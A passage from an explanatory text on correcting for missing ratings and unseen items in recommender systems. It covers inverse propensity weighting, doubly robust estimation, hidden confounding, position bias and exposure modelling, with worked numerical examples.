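This is awkward because overlooked films and songs may be the ones most worth recommending. Cañamares and Castells, in *On the Optimal Non-Personalized Recommendation*, consider a service that shows everyone the same ranking but skips whatever a person has already rated. They prove that, if people's ratings of different items are independent, the service does best by ranking each item according to

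$$\Pr(\text{liked} \mid \text{not rated}).$$

A song that nearly everyone likes may do poorly by this standard if most of the people who like it have already rated it. A little-known song does well if most people who haven't rated it would enjoy it, and the assumption that missing ratings are low is most misleading for such songs.

Cañamares and Castells ran an experiment with about 1,000 people and 1,000 tracks, which they drew at random from the catalogue of the streaming service Deezer. Each person heard clips of about 100 tracks, without the title or artist, and reported whether they liked each one and whether they already knew it. The researchers treated the answers about familiar tracks as the ratings a recommender would have, and used the answers about unfamiliar tracks to judge its recommendations. When the recommender had all the answers about familiar tracks, ranking by average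 rating beat a random order, but ranking by the number of people who liked a track did not.

The popular tracks were at a disadvantage, though. Nearly everyone who heard "I Will Survive" already knew it, so the service could recommend it almost only to people who had never been asked about it. Cañamares and Castells counted all those people as disliking the song, which they acknowledge may have been unfair, since some might have enjoyed it.

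## The online coat shop: weighting ratings by their chance of being recorded

Steck and Xin filled the gaps in their data with low guesses. Another approach leaves the gaps empty and gives some of the recorded ratings extra weight, so that they also represent similar missing ratings. Statisticians had long used such weights in medical research and surveys. In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues adapted them to recommender systems and set up a small online coat shop to test them.

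Schnabel and colleagues hired 290 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person browsed a simple online shop with 300 coats, using filters and turning pages, to find the coat they most wanted to buy. Each then gave one to five stars to 24 of the coats they had explored and to 16 coats drawn at random. The researchers trained their models on the 6,960 self-selected ratings, which resemble what a real shop collects. They tested the models on the 4,640 random ratings, which show what the same people think of coats they might never have looked at.

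### One rating that counts as twenty-five

Suppose 100 people could rate a particular coat. Fifty would give it five stars and fifty would give it one star, so the true average is 3.00. People who like the coat rate it with probability 0.4, and people who dislike it rate it with probability 0.04. On average, the shop receives 20 five-star ratings and 2 one-star ratings, and 78 people don't respond. The shop could handle this in three ways:

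| Treatment of the missing ratings | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | (20 × 5 + 2 × 1) / 22 | 4.64 |
| Count each as one star | (20 × 5 + 80 × 1) / 100 | 1.80 |
| Weight the recorded ratings | (50 × 5 + 50 × 1) / 100 | 3.00 |

In the last row, each five-star rating counts 1/0.4 = 2.5 times, so 20 of them represent 50 people. Each one-star rating counts 1/0.04 = 25 times, so the 2 of them represent the other 50. The shop has used only the fact that dislikes are rarely recorded, without assuming anything about whether a silent person likes the coat.

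This is inverse propensity weighting. In general, the estimate is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\text{recorded}} \frac{\delta_i}{p_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs of person and item, $p_i$ is the propensity of pair $i$, and $\delta_i$ is whatever the analyst wants to average. This could be the star rating, as here, or the error in a recommender's prediction. In the second case, $\hat{R}$ estimates how well the recommender would do across all pairs, and a designer can train the recommender by making $\hat{R}$ as small as possible.

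The proof that the method is right on average takes one line. Let $o_i$ be 1 if the shop has a rating for pair $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average value of $o_i$ is $p_i$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{R}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{E}[o_i]\,\frac{\delta_i}{p_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i\,\frac{\delta_i}{p_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \delta_i.$$

A rating with a 1 in 25 chance of being recorded counts 25 times if it is recorded and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once. The proof works even if people influence each other's decisions to rate. But the proof requires the true propensities, and none can be zero.

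### Being right only on average

Two one-star ratings is the average number, and the shop will often get more or fewer. This table keeps the five-star ratings at 20 and varies the others:

| One-star ratings received | Chance | Weighted estimate | Self-normalized estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 27% | 2.75 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 28% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 18% | 3.25 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 9% | 3.50 | 2.33 |

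The weighted estimate moves in an odd direction, since every extra one-star rating *raises* it. This happens because the formula always divides by 100 people, even when the weights add up to some other number. With three one-star ratings they add up to 125. The self-normalized version divides by the sum of the weights instead:

$$\hat{R}_{SN} = \frac{\sum_{i\,\text{recorded}} \delta_i/p_i}{\sum_{i\,\text{recorded}} 1/p_i}.$$

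This estimate falls when more people dislike the coat, and it is always between one and five stars. It is slightly biased and often varies less than the plain version, though not in this example. In a simulation by Schnabel and colleagues, it reduced the random variation in one measure of a recommender's performance but not in another.

The instability gets worse as propensities shrink. If people who dislike the coat rated it with probability 0.004, each one-star rating would count 250 times. About 82% of the time, the shop would receive no one-star ratings and the plain estimate would be 2.50. A single one-star rating would raise it to 5.00. Real data can also produce large weights. By the Yahoo estimates, listeners had rated only 1.1% of the songs they would give two stars, so each of those ratings would count about 90 times.

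*Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) describes clipping, which sets a minimum propensity, as a widely used remedy. With a minimum of 0.1, each one-star rating in the original example counts 10 times instead of 25. This makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the original bias, raising the self-normalized average from 3.00 to 3.86.

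### A score that prefers the worse recommender

Missing ratings can also mislead a designer choosing between two recommenders. Schnabel and colleagues showed this with 100,000 ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They used a model to fill in every missing rating and adjusted the results to a realistic mix of high and low ratings. Then they hid 95% of the ratings, making a four- or five-star rating 64 times as likely to remain visible as a one-star rating.

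They compared two artificial predictors. Both were perfect except that they wrongly predicted five stars for the same number of pairs. The first made this mistake on one-star films and the second on four-star films, so the first was clearly worse. These are their average errors, in stars:

| Predictor's mistake | True error | Average over surviving ratings | With weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one-star films for five-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
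| Takes four-star films for five-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

Measured only on the recorded ratings, the worse predictor seems about 16 times as accurate as the better one, because it makes its mistakes on films that people in the simulation hardly ever rated. A designer relying on this score would deploy a system that recommends films people hate.

The researchers had set the propensities themselves, so the weights in this test were exact. When they estimated the propensities instead, weighting still never did worse than the unweighted average, even with very poor estimates. But the estimates were poor only because they came from small samples. The researchers had built the correct assumption into the estimation method, that propensity depends only on the rating, and this assumption may not hold in a real shop.

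### Coats and songs

On real data, weighting reduced the mean squared error on randomly chosen coats from 1.202 to 1.093, so a typical error fell from about 1.10 stars to 1.05. The improvement was much larger on the Yahoo songs, where the mean squared error fell from 1.891 to 0.989 and a typical error fell from about 1.38 stars to 0.99.

One reason for the difference may be how the researchers estimated the propensities. For the songs, they used the same method as Marlin and colleagues. They set aside 5% of the random test ratings, about 2,700, and compared them with the chosen ratings to estimate a propensity for each number of stars. These propensities depend on the rating itself, as they should when ratings are missing not at random, but estimating them requires random ratings, which most services don't have.

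For the coats, they predicted how likely each shopper was to rate each coat from recorded facts, such as the shopper's age group and interest in fashion and the coat's type and colour. This method doesn't need ratings of randomly chosen coats. But it assumes that, among shoppers and coats with the same recorded facts, liking a coat has no effect on whether the shopper rates it. That is hard to believe here, because the shoppers were looking for the coat they most wanted.

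Both methods are simplifications. The song method gives all five-star songs the same propensity, however many people have heard them. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) points out that the usual estimates depend on only one factor, either the rating or the item's popularity, and proposes using both.

Some of the Yahoo improvement could come from lowering every prediction by the same amount, without changing which songs the service recommends. Listeners gave random songs much lower ratings than the songs they chose, so a model trained on chosen songs predicts too many stars for nearly everything. Lowering all its predictions equally would greatly reduce the squared error.

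### Adding predictions for the missing ratings

Weighting makes no attempt to guess what a silent person thinks, although a model could often make a decent guess. Doubly robust estimation makes a prediction for every pair and then uses the weighted ratings to correct the predictions. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *TDR-CL*, give the formula as

$$\hat{R}_{DR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left[\hat{e}_i + \frac{o_i\,(e_i - \hat{e}_i)}{\hat{p}_i}\right].$$

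Here $e_i$ is the recommender's error on pair $i$, which the analyst can calculate only if the pair has a rating. A second model predicts this error for every pair, and $\hat{e}_i$ is its prediction. The estimated propensity is $\hat{p}_i$. The fraction measures how far off the predictions were on the recorded pairs and scales this up to represent the rest.

The same arithmetic works for the coat's average rating. Suppose a model predicts four stars for the 50 people who like it and three for the 50 who don't, so its average prediction is 3.50. The 20 recorded five-star ratings are each one star above the prediction and count 2.5 times, which adds 50 stars. The 2 recorded one-star ratings are each two stars below the prediction and count 25 times, which subtracts 100. The net correction is −50 stars over 100 people, or −0.50 per person, which lowers the estimate from 3.50 to 3.00.

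The method is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are right:

| Predicted stars | Propensities used | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (4 and 3) | Right (0.4 and 0.04) | 3.00 |
| Right (5 and 1) | Wrong (0.22 for everyone) | 3.00 |
| Wrong (4 and 3) | Wrong (0.22 for everyone) | 4.23 |

Good predictions also make the estimate steadier. If the model predicted 4.8 and 1.2 stars, one extra one-star rating would move the doubly robust estimate by 0.05, compared with 0.25 for plain weighting.

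In the last row of the table, the correction did harm, because the uncorrected predictions averaged 3.50. Li, Lyu and colleagues expect both models to be at least slightly wrong in practice. How much this matters depends on the product of the two errors. Li, Zheng and Wu (2022), in *StableDR*, write the bias as the size of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{(\hat{p}_i - p_i)(e_i - \hat{e}_i)}{\hat{p}_i}.$$

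The method's main attraction is that two small errors multiply to a very small one. But the product is divided by the estimated propensity, so the result can still be huge when the propensity is tiny. The second model also learns from recorded pairs and must extrapolate to unrecorded ones, which may be quite different. Li, Zheng and Wu's own method adjusts the propensities and self-normalizes the weights to limit these problems.

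The doubly robust method, which combines predictions with weighting, does well in simulations. Li, Lyu and colleagues used incomplete ratings to estimate the error of six artificial film predictors. For the first predictor, the estimate was off by 6.9% with no correction, 54.4% with predictions alone, 3.4% with weighting and 1.4% with the doubly robust method.

### Options with no chance of a rating

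Of the same 100 people, 50 would give the coat fewer than five stars. If those 50 never rate it, the shop receives 20 ratings, all five stars. Plain weighting then gives an average of 2.50, and the self-normalized version gives 5.00. The true average is 3.00 if the 50 would each give one star, and 4.50 if they would each give four. The shop's data are the same in both cases, so no weighting can give the right answer in both.

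Doubly robust estimation doesn't solve this, because its correction never applies to people who never respond. For them, the estimate depends entirely on the predictions, so it is right only if those predictions are right on average, which the shop can't check.

Every pair must have some chance of a rating, which is the positivity condition that also came up with chatbot comparisons. The coat shop arguably meets it, since people could page through all 300 coats, although someone who filtered for women's coats had almost no chance of exploring a men's one. Many real services break the condition by design. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives the example of a system that never recommends the same item to someone twice. The propensity of a second recommendation is zero, so its weight would be infinite. The paper instead uses responses from times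 when a recommendation was possible, assuming that the person would respond in the same way at any time.

The more direct solution is to show some items at random. *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (2025), which studies services that recommend people to each other, suggests a small amount of random exposure when trying every pair is infeasible. It reports that if some pairs still have no chance of being shown, analysts usually drop them or limit the weights, and that limiting the weights may introduce bias. If analysts drop those pairs, the results no longer cover them, and they may include the options a person has never had the chance to choose.

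### Wrong propensities and hidden causes

Propensities that are merely wrong do less harm. Suppose the shop believes that people who dislike the coat rate it with probability 0.08, twice the true figure. The plain estimate is then 2.75 on average. If the shop believes the probability is 0.02, half the true figure, the estimate is 3.50. Guessing too low produces twice the error here, and it also makes the weights larger and the estimate less stable. Schnabel and colleagues' theory likewise suggests that it can be better to overestimate small propensities. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes finding good propensities as a major remaining challenge.

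A more serious problem is hidden confounding, in which something the shop hasn't recorded affects both whether people rate an item and whether they like it. Li (2026), in *PUID*, gives a shopper's salary as an example. Suppose the shop sells an expensive coat to two groups of 50 people:

| | Would like the coat | Chance of rating it | Ratings received | Of which likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher salary | 30 of 50 | 0.4 | 20 | 12 |
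| Lower salary | 10 of 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 1 |

Of the 100 people, 40 would actually like the coat. A shop that knew their salaries could weight 12 of the likes by 2.5 and the other one by 10, which gives the correct total of 12 × 2.5 + 1 × 10 = 40. A shop that doesn't know anyone's salary knows only that 25 of the 100 people rated the coat, so it gives every rating a weight of 4 and concludes that 13 × 4 = 52 people would like it.

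The shop's propensity estimate of 0.25 is correct given what it knows. Li restates an earlier theorem that weighting and doubly robust estimation are both biased in this situation. If the shop predicts from its 25 ratings that each person has a 52% chance of liking the coat, the doubly robust estimate is also 52%, because the predictions match the recorded ratings on average and there is nothing to correct.

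One response is to assume a limit on how strong the hidden causes could be. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems*, describe an earlier method that puts the true weight, $1/p$, between $1+(1/\hat{p}-1)/\Gamma$ and $1+\Gamma(1/\hat{p}-1)$, and trains the recommender for the worst case in that range. The designer chooses $\Gamma$, where $\Gamma=1$ means no hidden confounding. In the salary example, $\Gamma$ has to be at least 3 for the range to contain the true weights. Each rating could then count between 2 and 10 times, and the share of people who like the coat could be from 18% to 84%. That range includes the true share but is too wide to be of much use to the shop. Li's method sets a separate limit for each pair, which is tighter where the recorded facts predict exposure well.

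Zhang and colleagues prefer to model the unrecorded influences on whether people rate an item and how much they like it. They assume that these influences jointly follow a bell curve, and they estimate the correlation from the data. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.6, the mean squared error was 3.61 without correction, 3.41 with weighting, 3.26 with doubly robust estimation and 1.52 with their method. But the researchers had generated the influences from a bell curve, so the simulated data were guaranteed to fit their assumption.

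A third option is to collect some random ratings. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) uses a few of them to adjust a model trained mainly on ordinary data. On the coats, its best version scored 4.2% higher than the best existing method on a measure of the top five recommendations. Random ratings avoid the problem because neither salary nor taste can affect which coats a random draw selects. The drawback is that people have to look at things they probably won't like.

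### Do the improvements last?

Recent comparisons on the same coats and songs find smaller benefits than the original study did. Most measure whether a model puts items in the right order. The usual score, AUC, is the chance that the model ranks an item people liked above one they disliked, so guessing scores 0.5. Khatami, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues, and Li all report such scores on the randomly chosen items:

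| Study | Items | No correction | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Coats | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.768 |
| Khatami and colleagues | Coats | 0.791 | 0.789 | – |
| Li | Coats | 0.661 | 0.663 | 0.680 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Songs | 0.682 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| Li | Songs | 0.587 | 0.593 | 0.613 |

(Li averages the score over individual people, so those figures aren't comparable with the others.)

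Weighting made almost no difference on the coats. Doubly robust estimation helped a little, but in Zhang and colleagues' results the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. On the songs, both corrections helped modestly. The contrast with the halved error on songs in 2016 is probably due partly to the measure, since lowering all predictions equally can't improve a ranking. The propensities may also contribute, because Zhang and colleagues estimated theirs without random ratings, which is a fairer test of what an ordinary service could do. Their own method for hidden causes scored 0.775 on the coats, against 0.770 for the best earlier method.

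Weighting may be more useful for testing a recommender than for training one. Khatami and colleagues trained a model on the self-selected coat ratings and compared how well different test sets predicted its performance on random coats. The model's recall, the share of liked coats that it identified, was 22% on random coats, 70% on an ordinary self-selected test set and 20% on a weighted one. For AUC, though, weighting closed only about a fifth of the gap between the self-selected and random results.

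Almost all of this evidence comes from a few small datasets. *ConAlign* (2026) still tests on the coats, the Yahoo songs and a set of short-video records. It aims for accuracy on randomly shown items without losing accuracy on ordinary data. A shop might reasonably care about both, because it will mostly choose among coats that a customer has a fair chance of liking.

The largest test outside these datasets used web search. Baidu, a Chinese search engine, released records of 1.2 billion search sessions, along with experts' judgments of how relevant nearly 400,000 results were. The propensity here is the chance that someone looks at a given position on the page. People are less likely to look at results further down, so clicks there get more weight. The team that released the data found that four standard corrections did no better overall than training on the raw clicks.

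Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, had reason to doubt those experiments, because a random ordering of the results scored higher than any of the trained models. They removed placeholder documents (more than 20% of the data) and trained new models. The corrections reliably improved predictions of clicks, but they didn't reliably improve the ranking as judged by the experts. The choice of training objective and of the information supplied about each result made much more difference. The theoretical guarantee therefore doesn't ensure better results on a real search engine, though this isn't conclusive evidence against the corrections, because experts and users may disagree about what is relevant.

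Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2025), in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank*, report more success on the Baidu data with a method from economics that doesn't use propensities. The method first predicts each result's position from its recorded features and takes the difference between the actual and predicted positions. This difference reflects whatever else moved the result up or down the page. The method then trains a model to predict clicks from the features and from the difference multiplied by each feature. These extra terms absorb the effect of position during training, and the search engine sets them to zero when it ranks new results.

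The method's advantage is that it can allow for hidden causes that affect both position and clicks. It requires positions to be harder to predict for some kinds of result than for others, which the researchers confirmed on three benchmark datasets. The features must also be unrelated to the hidden causes of clicks and to the way those causes vary together with the hidden causes of position. The researchers argue that the features meet these conditions because they are fixed before anyone sees the page. But a feature fixed in advance can still be related to something unrecorded, as a shopper's age is to salary.

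Islam and colleagues' neural network scored 0.553 on the Baidu data, on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.415 without correction and 0.437 for a doubly robust method. An older method that estimates propensities scored 0.532, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the new technique. Islam and colleagues tuned all the methods in this test using relevance judgments, which a company with only click data wouldn't have. Their results are also hard to reconcile with those of Hager and colleagues, who found no reliable benefit from the older corrections on data from the same source. Hager and colleagues also found that the training objective and features could change the results greatly, so the two sets of methods should be compared using the same objective and features.

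## Viewing and click logs: separating "not seen" from "not wanted"

The coat shop had only a few ratings from people who disliked a coat, but weighting could make each of them count for many. Click and viewing logs contain no negative ratings, so a recommender that learns from them has to look for evidence of dislike among the items a user didn't click or watch.

### Blanks as weak dislikes

Hu and colleagues' television recommender used four weeks of records from about 300,000 set-top boxes. Around 17,000 programmes aired in that time, giving about 5 billion pairs of box and programme. Only 32 million of those pairs, or 0.6%, had any viewing.

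Hu and colleagues gave each pair two numbers. The preference $p$ is 1 if the box played any of the programme and 0 if it didn't. The confidence is $c = 1 + 40r$, where $r$ is the number of times the box played the whole programme, so one full viewing has 41 times the weight of a blank. Their model describes each viewer and each programme with a list of numbers, $x_u$ and $y_i$, and multiplies the lists together to predict the preference. Leaving out the term that limits complexity, training minimises

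$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\,(p_{ui} - x_u \cdot y_i)^2.$$

Researchers now call this weighted matrix factorization. Every blank counts as a dislike, but a weak one.

The test used a version of the model in which confidence depends on the logarithm of viewing time. The model ranked all the programmes for each viewer, and the researchers checked where the programmes watched in the following week fell in that ranking, leaving out any the viewer had already watched in the first four weeks. On average, these programmes were 8.35% of the way down the list, compared with 16.46% when programmes were ranked by popularity and an expected 50% for a random order. With 100 numbers per viewer, giving blanks a lower weight than viewings improved the average position from 10.49% to 8.56%.

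Like Steck and Xin's Netflix test, though, this one uses only recorded choices, so a model can do well by predicting both what people will come across and what they like. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the real purpose of a recommender is to point people to things they might otherwise have missed, not to predict their behaviour.

They also knew that the blanks had different causes and should have different confidence levels, but they gave every blank the same level because it saved a lot of computation.

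### Every taken item against every untaken one

*BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) gives another reason not to fill the blanks with zeros. A recommender has to rank the items a person hasn't taken yet, and training gives all of those the same target of zero. A model flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly would predict zero for all of them and couldn't rank them. Models trained this way work only because designers limit how closely they can fit the data.

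Their own method, Bayesian personalized ranking, learns from comparisons. It assumes that a person prefers each item they took to each item they didn't take, and it draws no conclusion about two untaken items. Again leaving out the term that limits complexity, training maximises

$$\sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat{x}_{ui} - \hat{x}_{uj})}},$$

where $\hat{x}_{ui}$ is the model's score for an item $i$ that person $u$ took and $\hat{x}_{uj}$ is its score for an untaken item $j$. Someone who has taken 100 items out of 17,000 supplies 1.69 million comparisons, so the method trains on random draws from them.

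The fraction is the Bradley–Terry formula, which chatbot developers use to learn from people's choices between two answers shown on the screen. In viewing and click logs, the person may never have seen the losing item, so any comparison can wrongly count an unseen item as a disliked one.

In the opening example, the service shows the jazz track to 10% of listeners and the pop track to 90%, while 30% would like the jazz track and 10% would like the pop track. If tastes and exposures are all independent, 2.7% of listeners play only the jazz track and 8.7% play only the pop track, so the comparisons favour pop by about 3 to 1. If everyone had heard both tracks, 27% would have liked only the jazz and 7% only the pop, which favours jazz by nearly 4 to 1.

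### Guessing whether a blank was seen

Liang, McInerney and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, try to work out which blanks people saw. If a person clicks exactly when they see an item and like it, then

$$\Pr(\text{seen} \mid \text{no click}) = \frac{\theta(1-\gamma)}{1-\theta\gamma},$$

where $\theta$ is the chance of exposure and $\gamma$ the chance of relevance, as before. Suppose a listener had a 50% chance of coming across each of two songs and played neither. If the listener had a 90% chance of liking the first song, the chance that they came across it is only 9%. If they had a 10% chance of liking the second, the chance that they came across it is 47%. The first blank should therefore count for much less than the second. (The actual method uses the height of a bell curve in place of $1-\gamma$, but the reasoning is the same.)

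Listeners' tastes and exposure are both unknown at the start, so exposure matrix factorization estimates them in turn. It estimates exposure from its current estimates of listeners' tastes. It then re-estimates the tastes, weighting each blank by the chance that the listener saw the item, and updates each item's average exposure. It repeats these steps until its predictions stop improving.

One listener in the study mostly played indie rock. The training data had no plays by this listener of the two most popular songs in the dataset, "Dog Days Are Over" by Florence and the Machine and a Katy Perry hit. According to the model, the listener probably hadn't come across the first and probably didn't like the second. The model was right that the missing play of "Dog Days Are Over" wasn't a refusal, but the listener had in fact played the song, and the researchers had held that play back for testing.

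The weakness is that the model estimates exposure partly from its prediction of the listener's taste. If an indie fan had heard "Dog Days Are Over" many times and couldn't stand it, the model would also treat that blank as a song the fan hadn't heard.

Outside information about exposure can help. A New Yorker who has never visited a certain restaurant in New York may well have passed it over, but not having visited one in Las Vegas is little evidence of their taste. Liang and colleagues found that their recommendations improved when they used the location of venues or the topics of academic papers to estimate exposure. They also found that results were very sensitive to the initial assumption about the chance of exposure, so they let the model learn it.

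The basic method was only slightly better than weighted matrix factorization. Recall in the top 20 recommendations rose from 0.128 to 0.139 for bookmarks of academic papers and from 0.195 to 0.201 for songs, but fell from 0.122 to 0.118 for visits to venues. These tests also relied on recorded choices.

### A click that counts as ten likes and minus nine dislikes

Saito and colleagues had a better test, because the Yahoo data includes ratings of randomly chosen songs. They also worked out what the earlier methods were really optimising. Let $L_1$ be the penalty for a prediction if the person would like the item, and $L_0$ the penalty if they wouldn't. A designer who knew everyone's tastes would minimise the average of

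$$\gamma L_1 + (1-\gamma)L_0.$$

If a click has weight $c$ and a blank has weight 1, weighted matrix factorization instead minimises, on average,

$$c\,\theta\gamma L_1 + (1-\theta\gamma)L_0.$$

The two agree for every pair only if everyone sees everything and $c$ is 1. Adjusting $c$ doesn't solve the problem. With squared penalties, the best prediction under the second formula is $c\theta\gamma/(1+(c-1)\theta\gamma)$. If $c$ is 10, this gives 0.24 for the jazz track and 0.50 for the pop track. A larger $c$ raises both numbers, but the track with more clicks always ranks higher.

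Saito and colleagues prove that exposure matrix factorization is biased too, and attribute the bias to the extra weight it gives to items people often see. Their proof treats the estimated exposure as a fixed number, although it depends on whether the person clicked. When this dependence is included and the exposure estimates are exactly right, the method's average loss for each pair is $\theta$ times the ideal one. The best prediction for each track on its own is then correct, but the pop track, which nine times as many people see, has nine times the weight. A model with a limited list of numbers for each person cannot fit every item exactly, so it will fit the popular items better and the rare ones worse.

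Their alternative divides each click by its propensity:

$$\frac{Y}{\theta}L_1 + \left(1-\frac{Y}{\theta}\right)L_0,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a click and 0 for a blank. For the jazz track, with a propensity of 0.1, the weights are:

| | Weight as a like | Weight as a dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 10 | −9 |
| Blank | 0 | 1 |

A negative weight looks strange, but the totals come out right. Among 1,000 listeners, 30 click on the jazz track and 970 don't. The clicks count as 300 likes. The blanks count as 970 dislikes, from which the clicks subtract 270, leaving 700. These are the figures the service would have if all 1,000 people had heard the track. (Xu and Denil's correction for robots relies on a similar subtraction.)

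The method doesn't identify which 270 blanks belong to people who would like the track. It still counts every blank as a full dislike, including that of a listener who would love the track but has never come across it. Only other clicks can offset a blank, chiefly clicks on the same track by people with similar tastes.

This works badly when clicks are very rare. Suppose the service shows the jazz track to only 1 listener in 1,000, so that each click counts as 1,000 likes and −999 dislikes. The expected totals are still 300 likes and 700 dislikes, but these are the likely outcomes:

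| Clicks from 1,000 listeners | Chance | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 22% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 3% | 2,000 | −1,000 |

The correction usually does nothing, and the service treats the track as one nobody likes. *Unbiased Implicit Feedback via Bi-level Optimization* (2022) gives this instability as one reason such methods can perform poorly, especially for items with few clicks.

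Saito and colleagues limit the problem by setting a minimum propensity, the same clipping discussed in the coat example. With a minimum of 0.2, each click on the original jazz track counts as 5 likes and −4 dislikes, and the totals become 150 likes and 850 dislikes. This halves the effect of chance variation in the number of clicks, but it also halves the estimated share of people who like the track. With a minimum of 1, the correction disappears and every blank counts as a dislike.

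They first tried the unclipped method in a simulation based on film ratings, where they set every user's tastes and exposure. It beat the uncorrected method at every level of exposure bias, but its advantage was relatively small when exposure was very unequal, which is when a correction is most needed.

Saito and colleagues tested the clipped method on the randomly chosen Yahoo songs, counting four or five stars as a like. They scored the top five recommendations by a measure that gives more credit for liked songs near the top. The clipped method scored 20.4% higher than exposure matrix factorization. On the less popular half of the songs, it scored 11.8% higher than the best older method. But when only the top recommendation counted, exposure matrix factorization did better on these less popular songs. They suspect the cause was their propensities, which they had estimated from each song's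 popularity and assumed to be the same for every listener.

### Two explanations for one click rate

The proof that the correction is right on average assumes that the service knows the propensities. It rarely does, and it can't work them out from clicks alone. Here are three explanations that fit the jazz track's click rate of 0.03 equally well:

| Assumed chance of exposure | Likes per click | Estimated share who would like the track |
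|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 3% |

All three rows predict 30 clicks per 1,000 listeners. Records from a million more listeners would let us estimate the click rate more precisely, but wouldn't help us tell which row is correct. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) analyse the problem for search engines and recommenders that place results in a list. They study a common kind of model that adds an effect for position to a score for the document's relevance. Suppose one document always appears first and another always second. If an analyst raises the effect of the first position and lowers the first document's relevance by the same amount, the model predicts exactly the same clicks, so the data can't show which document is more relevant.

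If the search engine sometimes swaps the two documents, the change in each one's clicks measures the effect of position. Only some documents need to move. If one has appeared in positions 1 and 2, and another in positions 2 and 3, the analyst can compare all three positions. Where no document has moved, the analyst can instead compare similar documents in different positions, as long as documents with similar recorded features are similarly relevant.

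Varying where items appear shows which are more relevant, but not how many people would want them. Suppose a music service shows a track on the home page to some randomly chosen listeners and in a submenu to others, and 9% of the first group and 3% of the second play it. The home page then gives a track three times as much exposure as the submenu, so the service can fairly compare tracks shown in the two places. But it still can't tell how many listeners would want a track, because the share who notice it on the home page could be 30% or 90%.

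To settle that, the service could make sure that 1,000 randomly chosen listeners notice the track. If 300 of them play it, relevance is about 0.3, and since the ordinary click rate is 0.03, exposure must have been about 0.1.

Logs of what the service displayed are easier to collect. If 100 of 1,000 listeners had the track on their screens and 30 of them played it, the service can set aside the blanks for the other 900 and calculate a play rate of 30%. But that rate applies only to those 100 listeners, whom the service may have picked because it expected them to like the track. As in Park's news app, a log may also list items that never reached the screen.

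Showing the same person an item repeatedly helps too. Suppose a listener has a 30% chance of liking a track and a 30% chance of noticing it each time it appears. After one appearance without a click, the chance that they like it falls to 23%. After five it is 7%, and after ten it is 1%. This assumes that the listener has a fresh chance of noticing the track each time, which isn't true of someone who never looks at that part of the screen.

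### Popularity as a stand-in for exposure

Without any of this information, researchers often estimate exposure from popularity. Saito and colleagues divided each song's number of clicks by that of the most-clicked song and took the square root. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiased Offline Recommender Evaluation for Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, had derived a rule of this type. Let $n^*$ be the number of recorded clicks on an item and $n$ the unknown number of people who would like it. They assume that services show an item in proportion to $(n^*)^g$, where $g$ measures how strongly the service favours popular items, and that people click everything they like among the items shown. They take the propensity to be proportional to $(n^*)^g\, n$. It must also equal $n^*/n$, the share of likes that the service recorded. Combining the two gives

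$$p \propto (n^*)^{(g+1)/2}.$$

The rule gives every user the same propensity for an item and leaves out any effect of recommendations on people's tastes. Yang and colleagues note that both are simplifications.

The rule still ranks the jazz track below the pop track. Suppose the pop track is the most-clicked item on the service. Saito and colleagues' version of the rule then gives it a propensity of 1 and the jazz track a propensity of 0.58. Dividing each track's click rate by its propensity gives an estimated appeal of 9% for pop and 5% for jazz, when the true figures are 10% and 30%. Pop would come first with any exponent below 1, because dividing each item's click count by that power of itself never changes the order of the items. The correction can therefore narrow the gap in estimated overall appeal between two items but can't reverse it, although it can change which items a particular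 person is recommended.

However, even a crude estimate can be useful. Yang and colleagues used theirs to weight the results when testing recommenders, which reduced the error by more than 30% on the Yahoo data.

*Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders*, from December 2025, argues that the usual rule penalises popular items too much. Nearly everyone has come across the top few hundred films, so differences in clicks among them probably reflect how many people like them. The paper replaces the power of $n^*$ with an S-shaped curve that levels off near 1:

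$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha-\beta\log(n^*+1)}}.$$

The designer chooses the slope $\beta$, and $\alpha$ sets the propensity to 0.5 midway between the least and most popular items on a logarithmic scale. If the least popular item has about 10 clicks and the most popular has about 100,000, the weights ($1/p$) are:

| Clicks | Square-root rule | S-shaped rule, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 11 |
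| 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
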